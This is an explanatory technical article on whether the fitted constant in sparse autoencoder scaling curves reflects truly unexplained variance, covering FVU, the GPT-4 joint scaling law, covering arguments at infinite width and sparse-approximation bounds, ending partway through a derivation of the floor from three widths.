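# Do the fitted asymptotes of sparse autoencoder scaling curves show variance that cannot be explained?

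## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder to leave variance unexplained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to copy the internal activity of a larger one. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity from a few entries in a long learned list of directions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person could name, such as "this text is in French". The copy is never exact, and although longer lists give better copies, the improvement slows. In several published studies, the formula that best fits the curve of error against list length includes a constant that does not shrink as the list grows. Researchers interpret this constant in different ways. It may measure a part of the network's activity that no list of this kind can capture. It may also come from the limited range of sizes that anyone has trained, from training that stopped too early,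 or from the formula itself.

### Activations and dictionaries

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called its activation (d is 768 in GPT-2 small). SAE studies usually take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Single coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret, because one coordinate tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network encodes. When features outnumber dimensions their directions have to overlap, but if only a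 few features are present on any one token, it may still be possible to work out which ones. An SAE attempts this in two steps:

Encoder: z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The vector x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The encoder turns the d entries of x into the n entries of z, where n is usually much larger than d. Each entry of z is a latent, and it adds its own direction, a column of D, to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. These columns form the dictionary, and n is its width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

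The function σ sets most of the latents to zero. Early SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and added a penalty on the size of the latents to the training loss. The penalty produces zeros, but it also shrinks the latents that stay active, so the reconstruction is too small. Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the penalty is unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Much of the later scaling work relies on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

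Suppose four latents have the values 5, 3, 0.4 and −2 before σ is applied. TopK with k = 2 keeps the 5 and the 3, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 4 on each latent keeps only the 5. TopK uses the same sparsity k for every token, but the number of active latents varies under JumpReLU, and researchers report its average, L0.

### The fraction of variance unexplained

The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the SAE's squared error by the squared error of a baseline that ignores the input and always returns the mean activation x̄:

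FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An FVU of 0 means that the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly, and an FVU of 1 means that it does no better than always outputting the mean input. Many papers call the same ratio the normalised mean squared error.

For example, the four activations (5, 1), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (3, −1) have a mean of (3, 1). Each lies at a squared distance of 4 from the mean, so the baseline's average error is 4. An SAE that returns (5, 2), (1, 1), (3, 2) and (3, −1) copies two activations exactly and misses the other two by a squared distance of 1. Its average error is 0.5 and its FVU is 0.5/4, or 0.125. It explains 87.5% of the variance and leaves 12.5% unexplained.

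Values from trained SAEs often fall in the same region. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists three SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model. Their normalised error was 0.255 with about 9 latents active on average, 0.163 with about 33, and 0.095 with about 82. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding sparsity, and any claim about a floor has to specify k. That k also has to be small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches d, as Gao and colleagues point out.

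The choice of denominator also matters. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation, whereas the FVU divides it by the squared distance from the mean, so the paper's losses are not quite on the FVU scale. Even when the formula is the same, a few large directions can dominate the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models with massive activations, which are unusually large values that occur in a few coordinates and at a few tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these values put about 99.9% of the variance along one direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. The paper's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. A curve of total FVU can therefore level off at a tiny value even when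 the SAE fails to explain a third of the variance outside one direction.

### Power laws, and what a constant does to them

Scaling studies train SAEs of several widths, hold k fixed and plot the error against n. The simplest curve that they try is a power law,

L(n) = A · n^(−α)

where A and α are positive numbers. Every tenfold increase in width divides the loss by the same factor, 10^α. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log n, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. A pure power law has no bottom, since with enough latents the loss drops below any value one cares to pick.

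Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple reason to expect such a curve. Suppose that activations are sums of separate features, each either present or absent, and that one latent can reconstruct one feature. The best dictionary of n latents then covers the n most common features, and the remaining error comes from the less common ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), the total frequency of the uncovered features is proportional to n^(−α), so the reconstruction error goes to zero as n grows. The curve would therefore need no constant term if activations had this form and training always found the best dictionary.

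Gao and colleagues found that adding one substantially improved their fits. The formula becomes

L(n) = A · n^(−α) + B

and its effect is easiest to see in invented numbers. Let A be 10 and α be 0.5. Without a constant, widths of ten thousand, one million and a hundred million give losses of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With B = 0.1 they give 0.2, 0.11 and 0.101. On logarithmic axes the slope at any width now equals −α multiplied by the share of the loss that can still shrink. It is −0.25 at ten thousand latents and about −0.045 at one million, so the line bends and flattens towards the height B. Nobody observes B directly. The fitting procedure infers it from how far the line has bent within the measured range of widths.

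Since the curve changes with sparsity, the full formula lets every term depend on k:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first part is the reducible loss. B(k) is the floor term, or fitted asymptote.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Papers often call B the irreducible loss. In the narrowest sense, this means only that B is the value that best fits the formula to the measured points. In a much stronger sense, the loss is irreducible if the infinite-width limit, the lowest error that SAEs of unlimited width could reach at a fixed k, is above zero. People who train dictionaries may instead mean a practical floor, error that stays almost unchanged across every width anyone can train, whatever happens at larger widths.

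It is easy to confuse one meaning of unexplained variance with another. Zaher and colleagues introduce B(k) as "variance no dictionary can capture at a given" L0, which describes the infinite-width limit. Shi and colleagues tabulate a fitted constant for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, but they are more careful, noting that the asymptote is an extrapolation beyond the measured widths.

Each of these claims can hold while another fails:

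- A fit can return a positive B although the infinite-width limit is zero, for instance when the true error is a sum of two power laws and the slower one looks flat over the measured widths.
- A practical floor can exist although the infinite-width limit is zero: an error proportional to n^(−0.01) does vanish eventually, but halving it takes 2^100 times as many latents, a factor of about 10^30.
- The infinite-width limit can be positive with no practical floor, as when the error stands at 0.3, the limit is 0.01 and every affordable increase in width still brings a clear gain.
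- In that same situation a pure power law may match all the measurements, so that the limit is positive and the fit shows no need for a constant.
- A positive B need not mean a practical floor either, since with A = 10, α = 0.5 and B = 0.1 the error still nearly halves between ten thousand and one million latents.

The exponent of 0.01 is invented, but real exponents could be very small. Gao and colleagues argue that unstructured noise in the activations would scale with an exponent close to zero, and they offer such noise as one explanation for the bend in their curves.

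### What depends on the answer

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) explain why the constant is a particular problem for the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to describe a network completely, from the bottom up, as a set of features and the circuits (something like small programs inside the network) that operate on them. If the error of SAEs went to zero at a reasonable rate, the main obstacle to a full inventory of features would be compute, and larger dictionaries would gradually complete it. If the infinite-width limit is above zero, no dictionary is large enough to complete the inventory, and researchers would have to allow more active latents or build a different kind of dictionary. A practical floor with a limit of zero would look much the same to researchers today, but a more efficient training method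 could still help, which it could not do with a true floor at fixed k.

The unexplained variance also matters to the network's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's text-prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This is a large drop in ability, even though very few of the SAE's latents were dead (had stopped activating).

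A complete description by SAE features requires that the error have no floor, but the absence of a floor does not guarantee that the features make sense. Gao and colleagues caution that wider dictionaries impose a looser bottleneck on the information passing through them, which makes a low error easier to reach. Some of the drop in error from widening the dictionary may therefore not come from better features.

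### "Dark matter"

Researchers often call the unexplained part dark matter. The label comes from "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a short note by Chris Olah in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic had recently trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features. Some represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but none represented the small coffee shops and street intersections there that Claude, Anthropic's language model, could answer questions about. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and raised the possibility that most features are too rare for anyone ever to resolve.

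Olah's dark matter thus consists of features that the dictionary has not found. A few months later, Engels and colleagues used the term for all the unexplained variance in activations, whatever its source, and split it into a part that a linear map of the activation predicts and a remainder. Most later discussion of SAE error follows their usage. The two senses lead to different expectations about the floor. In the idealised model of Michaud and colleagues, undiscovered rare features make up the tail that shrinks as n^(−α), so enough latents would remove their contribution. These features could help to produce a floor in practice, but in that model they cannot produce one that remains at infinite width. Such a floor needs another cause, such as structure in the activations that a sparse sum of directions fits badly.

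Shi and colleagues found that the term has since spread to quantities that have little to do with reconstruction error, including the share of influence in a traced circuit that passes through error terms. That share was 39% in one 18-layer model. It is based on weighted paths through a graph, so it cannot be used as an FVU, even when the two numbers are close.

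## Where does the floor term come from, and how large is it?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI added a constant to their scaling laws because the curves fitted poorly without one. No theory had predicted the constant, and they had expected the error to go to zero. For GPT-4 with 32 active latents, the fitted constant is about 0.20, so about a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained however wide the autoencoder became, if the formula still held.

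### Two ways to draw the curve

An SAE's error depends on both its width and how long it trains, so anyone drawing a scaling curve has to decide when to stop each run. Gao and colleagues used two stopping rules for SAEs trained on activations from GPT-2 small and from a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. They took the activations three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models, and scaled them all to the same length.

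The compute curve, L(C), gives the lowest error an SAE can reach with a fixed amount of computation, whether or not it has finished learning. The same computation can train a narrow SAE for a long time or a wide one briefly, and the curve uses the best combination of width and training time. Researchers plan the training of language models in the same way. Gao and colleagues thought this method was arguably unprincipled for SAEs, because people want the latents and use reconstruction only to find them.

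The convergence curve, L(N), gives the error at each width after the SAE has trained until the error stops falling, within a small tolerance. Gao and colleagues describe it as a bound on the best reconstruction their training method can achieve. It is more relevant to a floor than L(C) because limited compute no longer raises the error. It was also less sensitive to training details. Changing the batch size (the number of tokens processed between updates) substantially changed L(C), but on GPT-2 small, SAEs trained with different batch sizes converged to the same L(N) loss. However, training to convergence takes a lot of compute. The best learning rate was about four times smaller than for L(C), and wider SAEs needed more tokens.

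The constant improved the fit of both curves, though Gao and colleagues do not say by how much. It puzzled them because they had initially expected no constant. They reasoned that an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. Scaling laws for language models include an irreducible loss because even a perfect model cannot always predict the next word. This reason does not apply to an SAE, whose target is the same vector as its input.

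Gao and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the floor term. They hypothesize that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to nearly random, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly with width. The total error would then be a sum of power laws, which can resemble a power law plus a constant even though every part of it goes to zero. Even for pure Gaussian noise, they measured an exponent of 0.04, which means that the error halves each time the width grows by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million. Their explanation therefore suggests a practical floor, but gives no reason to think that the error stays above zero at infinite width.

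### The joint law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues then fitted one formula to converged SAEs of different widths and sparsities, all trained on GPT-4:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k · log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

The first exponential is the reducible loss and the second is the floor. With natural logarithms, which reproduce the range of errors in the published plot, the formula can be rearranged into the three functions of k from the general law:

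- A(k) = 0.61 · k^0.26
- α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 log k
- B(k) = 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

The exponent α(k) grows with k, so the reducible loss falls faster with width when more latents are active. The floor B(k) falls only slowly as k rises.

Each function has two constants, which all the SAEs share. The formula assumes that the floors for the five plotted values of k, from 32 to 512, lie on a power law in k, rather than fitting each floor separately. The floor at k = 32 therefore partly depends on errors measured at k = 512.

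The table applies the formula to four values of k. Its figures are calculated from the published constants, with 16 million latents taken as 2^24, and do not appear in Gao and colleagues' paper.

| k | Exponent α(k) | Floor B(k) | Reducible loss at 100,000 latents | Reducible loss at 16 million latents | Floor as share of total at 16 million | Increase in width that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
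| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.230 | 0.100 | 67% | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.074 | 72% | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.169 | 0.054 | 76% | 23 times |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.040 | 81% | 16 times |

At k = 32 and 16 million latents, the predicted error is 0.30, two thirds of which is the floor term. Halving the reducible third would take 71 times as many latents, more than a billion, and would lower the total only to 0.25. At k = 128, the predicted error is 0.23, and halving the reducible part would take 23 times as many latents, nearly 400 million, and lower the total to 0.20. If the formula is right, widening the dictionary further is a poor way to lower the error, even though the error is still somewhat above the floor.

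The floor also makes up much of the error in far smaller SAEs. It accounts for half the loss at about 240,000 latents when k = 32 and at about 80,000 when k = 128.

Increasing the number of active latents, k, barely lowers the floor. Doubling k lowers it by about 6%, and halving the floor would take roughly 3,500 times as many active latents, or over 100,000 per token starting from k = 32. The formula cannot hold at such large k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the activation dimension d.

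Gao and colleagues restrict their scaling law to small k. In GPT-2 small (d = 768), their trends begin to bend at around k = 256 and bend most clearly at k = 512. Many latents are then active on a large share of tokens, and the SAE's solution starts to resemble principal component analysis, which describes all the data using the same few high-variance directions. The error at k = 512 also becomes much less sensitive to width. This flattening has nothing to do with rare features or noise, but someone fitting a formula to these points could mistake it for a floor.

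The constants apply only to GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family at k = 32, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and had worse exponents. GPT-4's floor of 0.20 therefore can't be used to predict the floor for a small model. Later researchers have fitted separate constants to the Gemma Scope SAEs.

### How far to trust the fitted size

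The joint law comes without confidence intervals, so the uncertainty in B(k) is unknown. Rounding in the published constants adds little to it. At k = 32, rounding allows a halving factor between 67 and 75 and a floor between 0.198 and 0.200. Scatter in the underlying measurements is probably a larger source of error. For a related set of power laws, which cover training tokens, error and learning rate, Gao and colleagues warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse grid of learning rates.

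The figures for 16 million latents are also extrapolations. The width axis of the joint plot is labelled at 10,000 and 100,000 latents. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the resources to train it to convergence and say it is not part of a consistent L(N) series. Nobody can therefore check the prediction of 0.30 or 0.23 against a converged SAE of that width.

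Within the plotted range, the floor appears only as a mild bend in the curve. Under the joint law with k = 32, the slope on logarithmic axes falls from 0.102 at 10,000 latents to 0.087 at 100,000. The fitted floor of 0.20 depends on detecting this change and on assuming that the curve keeps flattening according to the formula.

The compute curve gives a second estimate, and it is much lower. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues print this fit for GPT-4:

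L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

C is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. With unlimited compute, one could train an SAE of unlimited width to convergence, so for any given k the compute curve and the convergence curve should level off at the same height. But the floor is 0.09 in the compute fit and between 0.157 and 0.199 in the joint law, across the five values of k in the joint plot. The absence of k from the formula for L(C) does not explain this gap, because the joint law's floor is above 0.09 at all five values.

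One possible reason is that a fit can trade the exponent against the constant. Over a limited range, a slowly falling curve with a low floor can look much like a faster one with a high floor. The compute fit falls slowly, since halving its reducible part takes about 3,800 times as much compute. It also includes wider SAEs, with a width scale labelled up to ten million latents, although many of them may have stopped well short of convergence. Because the two fits use different runs, we can't tell from comparing them which floor is closer to the truth. The size of GPT-4's floor is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two within a single paper.

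### Fits that have no floor

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted SAE errors without a constant in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, each of which is a single vector representing a whole text. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. The SAEs had between 3,072 and 12,288 latents, with k set to 16, 32, 64 or 128.

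For each k and each field, they fitted a pure power law, L(n) = c · n^(−α). The exponents range from 0.12 to 0.18 and mostly grow with k. For example, the fit for computer science abstracts is 0.67 · n^(−0.13) at k = 16 and 0.51 · n^(−0.18) at k = 128. They also fitted error against compute without an additive constant and found exponents between 0.11 and 0.16. They describe the scaling as precise and report R-squared values above 0.93, which means the formulas account for more than 93% of the variation in the errors they were fitted to.

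These fits are weak evidence against a floor because the widths span only a factor of four. The joint law for GPT-4 would also look almost straight over this range. At k = 32, its average slope is 0.107 between 3,072 and 6,144 latents and 0.103 between 6,144 and 12,288. The errors that O'Neill and colleagues tabulate are far too irregular to reveal such a small change. They cover four values of k in each of two fields, which gives eight series. From the first doubling of width to the second, the slope falls in three series, as a floor would require, and rises in five. For astrophysics abstracts, it falls from 0.18 to 0.08 at k = 32 but rises from 0.08 to 0.16 at k = 128, where the error even increases from 0.1033 to 0.1048 between 4,608 and 6,144 latents.

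Training may account for some of this irregularity. O'Neill and colleagues trained every SAE for about 13,200 steps regardless of width, so their curves correspond to neither of the stopping rules that Gao and colleagues used. None of the SAEs had dead latents at the end of training, which rules out one possible cause of uneven results. Embeddings of whole abstracts may also differ from a language model's internal activations, so a pure power law for the embeddings would not rule out a floor for the activations. Overall, a curve that goes to zero and a curve with a substantial floor fit the results about equally well.

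Anthropic's scaling results are harder to compare because they concern a different loss. For the four-layer model in its April 2024 update, Anthropic varied the number of latents and training steps, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' sizes. In the same update, Anthropic reported that the loss on a fixed dataset consistently decreased as the number of latents grew, up to several million. Anthropic later used scaling laws to choose the training settings for its SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had as many as 34 million latents.

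Sparsity can vary along a curve of this loss. Anthropic mentions cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%. Two points with nearly the same loss may therefore have quite different L0 values, while the floor term B(k) is defined for a single L0 value.

The penalty also creates a floor. An SAE has to activate some latents to reconstruct anything, so the combined loss would stay above zero even with an unlimited dictionary. The squared error would stay above zero too, because the penalty shrinks the latents. Even if every activation had a latent pointing exactly in its direction, the loss would be lowest when the reconstruction was too short by half the penalty's weight, or 2.5. This leaves a squared error of 6.25 per activation. Anthropic scales its data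 so that an activation with d dimensions has an average length of √d, so for d = 768 the remaining error would be a little under 1% of the squared length. This shrinkage cannot explain the much larger constants that Gao and colleagues found with TopK.

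## Would a dictionary of unlimited width still leave an error?

A TopK SAE of unlimited width need not leave any error. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct its input perfectly, because it can have a latent pointing in every direction. The floor of about 0.20 that they fitted for GPT-4 therefore cannot be the error at infinite width. But the error may fall so slowly as width grows that no trainable dictionary gets close to zero.

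### Covering the sphere with latents

Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before the SAE receives it, so the inputs lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions. They do not write out a proof of their footnote, but for such inputs it is short. Take n vectors of length 1, use them both as the columns of the decoder and as the rows of the encoder, and set the offsets to zero. With k = 1, the SAE then works as follows:

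- The encoder computes the inner product of the input x with each of the n directions, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.
- TopK keeps the largest of these values, which belongs to the direction at the smallest angle θ from x.
- The decoder multiplies this direction by cos θ, which gives the point on its line closest to x.
- The squared error is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ.

For any angle above zero, a finite number of directions is enough to put every point on the sphere within that angle of at least one of them. Enough directions will therefore bring the error below any positive value. On a circle, for example, eight evenly spaced directions put every input within 22.5° of the nearest one, so the error is at most 0.146. With 16 directions the maximum is 0.038, and with 32 it is 0.010.

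At unlimited width, the encoder need not add any error. Finding the best few latents for an input is a hard search problem in general, but with k = 1 a single linear layer followed by TopK solves it exactly. Larger values of k also work. With k = 32, for example, the 32 nearest directions in a dense enough dictionary all lie close to x, so an encoder that divides each value by 32 produces a sum close to x. Gao and colleagues start their TopK SAEs from random directions, with the encoder scaled so that reconstructions are as long as the inputs. They note that this initialization is already optimal at infinite width, although the error approaches the optimum very slowly as n grows.

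The latents TopK selects depend only on the direction of x, so the proof also covers inputs of different lengths. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the set of activations either, so curvature can slow the fall in a TopK SAE's error but cannot keep its limit above zero.

JumpReLU SAEs need a different argument, because any number of latents can pass their thresholds at once. On the unit sphere, the inputs that pass one latent's threshold form a round cap around its direction. By Vitali's covering theorem, small caps of unequal sizes can cover all but an arbitrarily small part of the sphere without overlapping. Nearly every input then activates exactly one latent, which points in almost the same direction as the input, so the limiting error is again zero if the inputs are smoothly distributed over the sphere. This argument requires inputs of equal length, because a long activation can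 pass the thresholds of latents that point well away from it. Zaher and colleagues found a small number of activations with unusually large norms in each layer of Gemma 2. The argument therefore does not determine the infinite-width limit for JumpReLU SAEs trained on such activations without rescaling each one.

### How slowly the error falls

Researchers in signal processing studied the rate long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They asked how well a sum of k vectors from a dictionary of n can approximate an arbitrary signal. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, proved a lower bound on the error for Gaussian noise. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, obtained the same rate by counting subspaces. In outline, for inputs with a uniform distribution over the unit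 sphere, the counting argument runs:

1. Any k latents span a flat subspace of at most k dimensions. Their best reconstruction of x is the nearest point in that subspace, so the squared error is the squared distance from x to the subspace.
2. For this error to be below e, the part of x in the other d − k directions must be shorter than √e. The probability of this is at most c · e^((d−k)/2), where c depends only on d and k.
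3. A dictionary of n latents contains fewer than (2.72n/k)^k sets of k latents. Even if their subspaces never covered the same input twice, the share of inputs with an error below e would be at most (2.72n/k)^k · c · e^((d−k)/2).
4. If this product is below one half, most inputs have an error above e. The product reaches one half only when e is at least a constant times n^(−2k/(d−k)).

The average error therefore cannot fall faster than n^(−2k/(d−k)). No encoder can beat this rate, because the argument already assumes that the SAE finds the best k latents for every input.

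With d = 768 and k = 1, the exponent is 2/767, or about 0.0026, so halving the error takes about 2^384 (roughly 10^115) times as many latents. The circle, where d = 2, has an exponent of 2, which is why each doubling in the example above cut the error to about a quarter.

Fletcher and colleagues' bound includes the constants as well as the rate. For Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, it becomes

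FVU ≥ N^(−2/(d−k)) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) · (1 − k/d)

where N is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. For d = 768 and k = 1, even the best dictionary of 16 million latents leaves at least 95% of the variance unexplained. With k = 32, the bound is 0.42 at 32,768 latents and 0.25 at 16 million, and it does not fall below 0.01 until the dictionary has more than 10^23 latents. Fletcher and colleagues remark that their bound goes to zero as the dictionary grows, but that it does so slowly when k is small compared with d.

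The table applies the exponent to noise in the activation dimensions of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B.

| Dimension d | Active latents k | Exponent 2k/(d−k) | Increase in width that halves the error | Fall in error over a 512-fold increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 1 | 0.0026 | 2^384 times | 2% |
| 768 | 32 | 0.087 | 2,900 times | 42% |
| 768 | 128 | 0.40 | 6 times | 92% |
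| 3,584 (Gemma 2 9B) | 1 | 0.0006 | 2^1792 times | 0.3% |
| 3,584 | 32 | 0.018 | 5 × 10^16 times | 11% |
| 3,584 | 128 | 0.074 | 12,000 times | 37% |

This lower bound has about the right slope. When k is at most a third of d, Mulayoff and Michaeli construct dictionaries that reach the same exponent. They split the coordinates into k blocks and give each block its own share of the latents. With d = 768 and k = 32, this replaces the problem of covering one 768-dimensional sphere with 32 problems of 24 dimensions each. These are much easier, so the error falls much faster with dictionary size when k is larger. Fletcher and colleagues checked their bound by simulation with k = 1 and k = 2, in up to 100 dimensions. The measured errors varied with dictionary size much as the bound predicts, and random directions did nearly as well as directions chosen to be as far apart as possible.

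Mulayoff and Michaeli also prove that no distribution of inputs is harder to cover to a given precision than one spread evenly over all directions, so real activations may be much easier to reconstruct. For example, inputs confined to a 10-dimensional subspace have an exponent of 2/9, or about 0.22, at k = 1, even if the surrounding space has 768 dimensions.

Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that approximating every possible signal is practical only at moderate sparsity, such as when k is about 0.3 of d. SAEs are far sparser. A k of 32 is 4% of the dimension of GPT-2 small and 0.9% of that of Gemma 2 9B. At these sparsities, no dictionary of trainable width can reach a low error by covering the whole space. When an SAE reaches a low error, the activations must have structure that makes them easier to reconstruct than noise.

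### Noise as an apparent floor

Gao and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.04 for SAEs with k = 32 trained on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. On GPT-2 small activations, which have a similar dimension, the exponent was about 0.26. If the width increases 512-fold, such as from 2,048 latents to about a million, the error falls by 80% with an exponent of 0.26 but by only 22% with an exponent of 0.04. A component of the error that shrinks this slowly could easily be mistaken for a constant.

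The measured exponent of 0.04 is less than half the 0.087 that the counting argument allows at k = 32. The encoder may account for much of the gap. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) analyses a greedy method that picks the best direction for the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. Each step multiplies the squared error by about n^(−2/d), so k steps give n^(−2k/d), which is almost exactly the bound when k is small. Jeong and Kim prove that this method is optimal in the limit of many dimensions, provided that the dictionary grows exponentially with the dimension. An SAE cannot use this method because its encoder compares every latent with the original input in a single pass. The highest-scoring latents all point partly towards the input, so they partly duplicate one another.

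Gao and colleagues explain the floor term with a spectrum of more and less structured components, with pure noise as the extreme case. Zaher and colleagues connect this idea to intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary locally. In the counting argument, the exponent at a fixed k gets smaller as the inputs fill more dimensions, which gives a reason for the connection.

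Two such components can produce a fitted floor. Suppose, for example, that at 2,048 latents a structured component contributes 0.30 to the error and falls with an exponent of 0.26, while noise contributes 0.20 and falls with an exponent of 0.04.

| Latents | Structured part | Noise part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 16,384 | 0.175 | 0.184 | 0.359 |
| 131,072 | 0.102 | 0.169 | 0.271 |
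| 1,048,576 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0.215 |

A power law plus a constant that passes through the first three totals has a floor of 0.13. It predicts 0.217 for the fourth, within 1% of the true value. But the true error goes to zero and would fall below the fitted floor at about a billion latents. Real measurements contain scatter, which makes the two formulas even harder to tell apart. The fitted floor does not measure the noise either, because the noise contributes more than 0.13 at every width in the table.

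The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Gao and colleagues showed that SAEs scale slowly on pure noise, but they did not show that activations contain noise, or how much noise would be needed to produce the constants they fitted.

Their experiment may understate how flat the scaling curve for noise would be. It used all 32 active latents to reconstruct the noise, but in a real activation most of them would be representing structured features. If only one or two were left for the noise, the exponent in 768 dimensions could be at most about 0.003 or 0.005, respectively. The curve would be flatter still in larger models, if the noise filled all their dimensions. This would agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that SAEs on larger models in the GPT-4 family have worse exponents, although larger models may also simply have more features.

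Noise probably does not explain the whole error, however. Removing noise that the network does not use should do little harm to its predictions, but GPT-4's predictions became much worse when Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. GPT-4 therefore uses at least part of the information that their largest SAE missed. The error from missing this information could still fall slowly as the dictionary widens if the information varies in many directions at once.

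### Does a limit of zero matter if the latents mean nothing?

A dictionary that reaches zero error by covering the sphere would be useless for interpretability, because each latent would stand for a small patch of activation space, whether or not that patch corresponded to anything a person could name. Gao and colleagues describe such a dictionary as "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and cite it as a reason not to judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity alone.

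A dictionary of finite width can also reach zero error on its training data. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each of those tokens, pointing along that token's activation, would reconstruct the whole training set perfectly with k = 1. It would be a list of the data, and it would still make errors on new text.

The irreducible loss could instead be defined as the lowest error an SAE can reach while its latents remain meaningful, which would exclude such dictionaries. That limit may well be above zero, and it would matter more to interpretability researchers than the one in the footnote. The scaling studies don't estimate it, because they fit reconstruction error, which extra latents can reduce whether or not they are meaningful. To estimate it, researchers would need a test of whether a latent is meaningful and a curve fitted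 only to dictionaries whose latents pass.

A more modest defence of the constant is that it might estimate the error that remains once the dictionary has captured the structure in the activations. Tiling the whole space works so badly at trainable widths that it cannot explain the low error of existing SAEs, so their curves mainly reflect how well they exploit this structure. The slow descent to zero would then begin far beyond any measured width. This interpretation is sensible, but it treats B as the height of a plateau, so it supports a practical floor rather than a positive limit as width grows without bound. It also assumes a clear break between structured and unstructured components. If the components form a continuous spectrum, as Gao and colleagues suggest, the height of the apparent plateau will depend on which widths the researchers measured.

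Zaher and colleagues introduce the floor term as variance that no dictionary can capture, but their conclusion is closer to the modest interpretation. There they describe the "geometric wall" of their title as an error that extra width reduces only slowly over the widths they can train. They add that finding out whether it persists at infinite width would require training more widths at every layer. More widths would help establish how long the plateau lasts. For TopK SAEs, though, the covering argument already shows that the error falls to zero at infinite width, so no measured plateau, however long, could show that the limit is above zero.

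## How firmly do the measured losses fix an asymptote?

The floor term cannot be the infinite-width limit of a TopK SAE, but it could still estimate the height of a plateau if the measured losses determine that height well. Often they don't, because small errors in the losses can greatly change the fitted floor.

### Solving for the floor from three widths

At a fixed k, the formula L(n) = A · n^(−α) + B has three unknowns, so three losses are enough to solve it. Let L1, L2 and L3 be the losses at widths n, rn and r²n, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. Each step multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, q = r^(−α):

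L2 − B = q · (L1 − B)

L3 − B = q · (L2 − B)

Eliminating q gives (L2 − B)² = (L1 − B)(L3 − B). The B² terms cancel, which leaves

B = (L1 · L3 − L2²) / (L1 + L3 − 2 · L2)

Subtracting the two equations also gives q = (L2 − L3) / (L1 − L2), which determines the exponent. If the losses lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, the floor is zero.

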